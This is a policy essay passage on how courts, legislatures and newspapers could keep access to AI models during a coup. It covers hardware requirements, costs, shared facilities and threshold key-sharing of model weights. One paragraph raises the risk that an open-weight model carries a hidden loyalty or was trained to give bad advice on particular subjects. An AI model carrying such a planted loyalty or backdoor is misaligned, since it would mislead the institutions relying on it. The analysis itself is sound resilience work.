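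Some customers could also keep their service during a general withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to prepare schemes that preserve access for national cyber security agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure. They do not mention courts or legislatures, but a law could add both to the list of protected customers and forbid the executive to remove them. A president who wanted to cut off his opponents would then have to break the law openly, and a provider's staff could check the list themselves.

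## Could defenders run capable models themselves?

A law can require a provider to keep serving a court, but the court still depends on the provider to comply. With local deployment, the court runs a model on hardware it controls and needs nobody's agreement to use it. The court needs a copy of the weights, accelerators with enough memory to hold them, electricity and cooling, software that connects the model to its users, and staff who have practised running it. Since most frontier weights are secret, the model is usually open-weight.

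Many businesses have turned to open-weight models for other reasons. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies want guaranteed control of their data. Vercel passes its customers' requests on to many different models, and the open-weight share of that traffic rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026, according to figures cited in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). But customers who use an open-weight model on somebody else's servers can still be cut off.

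### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

A model answers quickly only if its weights fit in the fast memory of its accelerators. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. With 4 bits for each number and 8 bits to a byte, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

The weights alone would need eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's B200. At 8 bits per number, they would take up 2,800 gigabytes and need fifteen.

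Moonshot published the 4-bit version. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company prepared the model for 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, which usually loses less accuracy than rounding the weights afterwards. But the format also stores a shared scale for each small block of weights, which makes the file larger. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes, or about 1,561 gigabytes. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so the model is about 25 gigabytes too large to fit.

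In practice, the model needs more memory than that. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, which makes free software for running open-weight models, gives a minimum of 16 B200s. It adds that the model "can barely fit" on a single server with eight B300s, newer accelerators with about 288 gigabytes of memory each.

The extra memory stores what the model has read and written in each conversation. One user reported in detail on Hugging Face about running Kimi K3 on 16 older H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each. On each accelerator, the weights took up about 103 gigabytes, and other overheads left about 8 for conversations. Altogether that was enough for about 309,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Kimi K3 can in principle read a million tokens at once. If twenty clerks shared this system, each could work with about 15,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 11,000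 words.

The system was also slow. A single user got about 17 tokens a second, and when 54 requests ran at once, a short reply typically took a minute. Kimi K3 reasons before it answers, so a question that needed 5,000 tokens of reasoning would keep a single user waiting for five minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a court seeking advice on a decree, but too long for monitoring a busy network. Newer hardware is much faster. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 when a small model guessed the next few tokens in advance.

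### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, far above the minimum, because a large system serves many users more efficiently. The model has 896 components called experts and uses 16 for each token. All 896 have to stay in memory, since the model may use any of them for the next token. Each of 64 accelerators would hold 14 experts and constantly exchange data with the others. Tom's Hardware explains that the recommended design keeps this traffic inside one very fast network.

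A larger system also has much more memory left for users' conversations after the model's weights are loaded. Sixteen B200s have 3,072 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,500, and sixty-four have 12,288, which leaves about 10,700. Four times as many accelerators therefore provide about seven times as much memory for conversations.

A company with thousands of customers needs that space, but a court with fifty lawyers probably does not. Runpod, which rents out AI hardware, considers one server with eight B300s suitable for testing and "low-concurrency internal serving", meaning a few users at a time.

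### Models that fit on one server or one computer

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, has one trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 500 gigabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* puts the total requirement at about 640 gigabytes and confirms that the model runs on eight H200 GPUs or four B300s, either of which fits in one server.

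A personal computer can run a much smaller model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. Its 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and 27 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can run the 4-bit version comfortably. The model became popular on Hugging Face faster than any before it, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

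### Money, electricity and practice

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. That is $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. The table applies those rates to smaller systems.

| System | Accelerators | Equipment cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on one server | 4 | $120,000–200,000 | 5–7 kW |
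| Kimi K3 on one server | 8 | $240,000–400,000 | 10–14 kW |
| Kimi K3 on two older servers | 16 | $480,000–800,000 | 21–29 kW |
| Kimi K3 as Moonshot recommends | 64 | $1.9–3.2 million | 83–115 kW |

Actual prices are probably higher, because a court buying eight of the newest accelerators has less bargaining power than a company buying 100,000. Even at twice these prices, a supreme court or a large newspaper could afford one server, but a local newspaper could not. The equipment is also on general sale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page for Dell's customers lists a Dell server that can run the model. But an institution that orders one only in a crisis may wait a long time for delivery because, as Akimitsu notes, only three companies make nearly all the fast memory.

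Getting the software to work can be harder than buying the machine. Within days of Kimi K3's release, the user with 16 H200s tried to run it with vLLM, but a fault filled about 130 gigabytes on each accelerator when the weights should have needed 98. Doubling the number of accelerators barely helped. The user then switched to another program, SGLang, and had to fix two more problems before the model would run. The software has presumably improved since, but a court technician who first met such a fault during a coup would probably not fix it overnight.

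Downloading the 1.56-terabyte file also takes time, about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second and nearly a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. By comparison, Egypt lost most of its internet connections in 20 minutes in 2011. In the user's report, a copy already on the institution's own disks was ready to answer questions 13 minutes after starting up.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing capacity to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as an API. Most businesses get open-weight models from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million of them. Gillin reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion, so the company that makes most AI accelerators now also owns the main source of open-weight models.

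### Four ways to run a model locally

| Arrangement | Model | Rough cost | Realistic users | After a provider closes | In a network shutdown | After a raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal machine | Small, such as Qwen3.8-27B | A few thousand dollars | Journalists, lawyers, citizens | Works | Works | One copy lost |
| Institution's own servers | Kimi K2.6 or K3 | $120,000 to several million | Supreme courts, legislatures, large newspapers | Works | Works inside the building | Lost, unless there is a second site |
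| Shared national or regional facility | Kimi K3 for many users | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Governments and groups of small states | Works | Works only for users with a line to it | Lost for all users |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | Frontier | Servers plus licence fees | Large companies and agencies | Depends on the licence and design | Depends whether it must contact the provider | Lost |

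Personal machines are the hardest for a usurper to control because there are so many of them. If police seize one reporter's laptop, everyone else's still works. Small models can already do useful work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava plants by photographing a leaf, using a model that runs on the phone. A 27-billion-parameter model could summarise a decree or sort leaked documents, but it would be a poor substitute for a frontier model when searching for intruders.

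An institution with its own server could do more demanding work, and some US agencies are getting this option. In June 2026 the software company Palantir announced a system that runs Nvidia's open models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to unsecured ones. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. That would protect them if a provider closed, though a usurper in the presidency would benefit too.

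Soldiers could confiscate a court's server or cut its power, but the model would be much harder to confiscate because all of Kimi K3 fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a newspaper in another city had a suitable server, court staff could load the model there. They would need to have arranged this with the newspaper and tested it at least once beforehand.

Small states and institutions could share the cost of a facility for running models. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over training from control over inference. Training is out of reach for nearly every country, but a country can control inference by running open-weight or licensed models on infrastructure under its own authority. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing models and training staff would add tens of millions a year, while adapting an open-weight model to a national language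 costs less than ten million. Governments have announced more money for training models than for inference, although nearly all the legal exposure comes from inference.

Some shared facilities already run large models. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* tells users of a Bulgarian cluster how to run an earlier Kimi model on one of its servers. In Britain, a group of companies is using the Isambard-AI supercomputer to build an open-weight national model. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, roughly fifty times what a 64-accelerator system needs. Such a facility could easily serve a country's courts and legislature.

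But a national facility would again leave defenders dependent on a single provider. Its director may report to a minister, and the software that queues users' jobs can put some users last. A usurper who ran the government could deny a court access to the facility without sending soldiers. A regional facility in a neighbouring country would be outside his control, but he could cut the connection to it. Defenders would be safer with a small server at each important institution and the shared facility for heavier work.

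Closed models on a customer's premises offer the best capability. On 3 December 2026, Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* reported that Amazon was making Anthropic's and OpenAI's models available inside customers' data centres through AI Factories, a product for organisations that are not allowed to send sensitive information elsewhere. Customers use the models through Bedrock, the same service Amazon uses to offer models in its cloud.

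A customer that runs a model on its own premises can still be cut off. A developer will want to stop customers from copying its weights, and could, for example, keep them encrypted and renew the key only while the licence is valid. If the developer were then ordered to stop renewing the key, the model would stop working when the key expired. Models can also be deployed without this kind of control. Anthropic, for example, cannot switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. A court that wanted the same independence would have to ask for it in the contract and test it by disconnecting the machines for a week.

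### What local deployment leaves open

A local model becomes outdated, and the hardware that runs it may not be able to run its successor. Moonshot's newest model needed four B300 GPUs in April 2026, but by July its newest, Kimi K3, needed eight. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) describes another Chinese model, announced in December, with 2.74 trillion parameters, nearly as many as Kimi K3. A court that bought a four-GPU server in the spring would still have a capable model, but could not run either of the newer ones.

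Chip makers or governments could also gain remote control over local servers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists remote enforcement in hardware among several ways to stop dangerous uses of AI. A chip might, for instance, need a new digital permit every few months to keep running at full speed. That could help a government deal with a stolen model or a reckless developer. But a usurper who controlled the permits could disable every local server in the country that needed them, and air-gapped machines might fail first because they could not receive a new permit.

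Sastry and colleagues recognise that controls on computing could centralise power. They recommend procedural safeguards and would exempt small-scale AI computing, which might include a court's single server. They also discuss preventing risky training runs through multiparty control, where several parties must agree. Applying the same requirement to disabling chips remotely would make that power harder to abuse. These were proposals in 2024, and some of the paper's policies still needed basic research.

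The supply of large open-weight models depends on a few developers, most of them Chinese. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of 2026. In each month, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. In the other two, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones.

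China could stop these releases, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Defenders' existing copies would keep working but fall further behind. A group of governments could then probably train its own replacement for an older model, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million to reproduce in 2026.

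### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In a letter of 22 July, the Little Tech Association argued that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of on whether its weights are public. The association accepted stricter rules for services run from China, but saw no reason to extend them to published weights on American machines unless the foreign company kept some control or access. This distinction is right for local deployment, because a court that runs Kimi K3 on an isolated server sends no data to the developer, Moonshot, which cannot turn the model off.

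Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, the Linux Foundation and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The leading closed-model developers did not sign. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing officials that same week to take the opposite view of Chinese models. Both sides had commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with open-weight models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

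By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Republican chairs of two House committees reopened the argument in a November report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs thought American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were creating a security risk by increasingly using Chinese models, and that it would take years to undo. They wanted to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

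The chairs have reason to worry, because Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its training data was put together. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what a model learned or whether someone gave it a hidden loyalty. If every court in the country had the same Chinese model as its fallback, one hidden flaw could mislead them all at once. Disconnecting the server from the internet would keep a court's questions private, but it would not correct a model that had learned to give bad advice on particular subjects.

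A ban would still affect defenders more than a usurper. Courts and newspapers would obey it in normal times, so they would have no Chinese model ready when they needed one. Someone planning to overthrow the government would have little reason to comply. American open models would reduce the need to choose between these risks. Two of these models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, would each fit on one large server, since their weights at 4 bits need about 280 and 476 gigabytes respectively. A ban would hurt defenders less if it took effect only after good American replacements existed.

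### Weights that also serve the usurper

A usurper can also run a local model, and nobody else can switch it off. He can train away its safeguards, and no provider keeps a record of what he asks. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model cannot recall the copies. Criminals and people trying to make weapons get the same weights as courts, so the dangers go well beyond coups.

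In its letter, the Little Tech Association pointed out that most people will use the largest open models through cloud companies, which can check identities, keep logs and limit use. Those controls can restrain ordinary criminals, who rarely own a server with eight B300s, but not a general or a president, who can easily get one. Defenders who use the model through a cloud company are also exposed to a cut-off again. Open weights do most for resilience when defenders run the model on their own servers, but the letter's safety argument is weakest there because the cloud companies' controls don't apply.

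Whether defenders gain from the open release of a frontier model depends on what the usurper already has. The table again uses a six-month lag and assumes that defenders have the hardware to run the best open-weight model.

| Usurper's own model | Frontier weights stay closed | A developer publishes frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Defenders 6 months ahead; level after a cut-off | Level |
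| Copy of a frontier model | Level; defenders 6 months behind after a cut-off | Level |

Publishing the weights gives away a lead that defenders might have kept over officers with no ally at a developer, but it prevents defenders from falling behind a president whose ministries already run frontier models on their own systems. People who mainly fear mutinous officers therefore have some reason to want frontier weights to stay closed, while those who fear a usurper inside the government or an AI company have some reason to want them published. The table leaves out how many copies each side can run, a factor that favours a government with a large data centre.

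Past experience is inconclusive. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but people shared the software anyway, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this case to open weights, and also point out that a control that eventually fails can still keep someone out for months or years. Delaying a usurper's access to a frontier model for that long could help defenders a great deal.

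### Between open and closed

A developer could release each model's weights after a delay, once better models were available and people had been given time to fix the flaws it could find. xAI did something similar in August 2025, when it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. Defenders would get a fallback that no Chinese company could withhold, and the usurper would gain little if open-weight models of similar ability already existed. But a delay long enough to be safe may leave the model too old to add much to what defenders already have.

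Developers could also place copies of their models with selected institutions, as Anthropic has done with the Pentagon. Companies and executive agencies have tried this, but there seems to be no public case of a court or legislature having a frontier model that its developer cannot switch off. Such a copy would protect a court from being cut off by the developer, as the military already is, but it would also add another site from which the model could be stolen.

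Several institutions could instead each hold an encrypted copy of a frontier model that none of them could open alone. A mathematical method could split the key into five shares, for example, so that any three would open the copy but any two would reveal nothing. The holders might be the supreme court, both houses of the legislature, a university and an allied country's parliament. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses, uses a related arrangement for the key that secures the top level of the domain name system, and requires several chosen outsiders to attend before anyone can use it. No AI developer is known to have tried sharing control of a frontier model this way.

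The number of shares required determines how the arrangement is likely to fail. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of siding with the usurper and, separately, a 30 per cent chance of being out of reach when defenders need the model. If the holders are independent, the chances are as follows.

| Shares needed, out of five | Usurper can open the copy | Defenders cannot open it |
|---|---|---|
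| Two | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Three | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Four | 0.05% | 47.2% |

If opening the copy requires three shares, a usurper can prevent it by arresting the leaders of both houses and the chief justice on the first night, because only two holders would still be free. Placing some shares abroad would help, as long as the people who hold them can still communicate with defenders at home. Requiring only two shares makes the copy easier to open in an emergency, but it also makes it much more likely that the usurper can open it.

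Whoever opens the sealed copy can duplicate it, so the arrangement protects the weights only until the copy is opened. The developer would also have to replace the sealed model with a newer one every few months. The institution that opens it needs a server large enough to run it and staff who have practised on an open-weight model of similar size.
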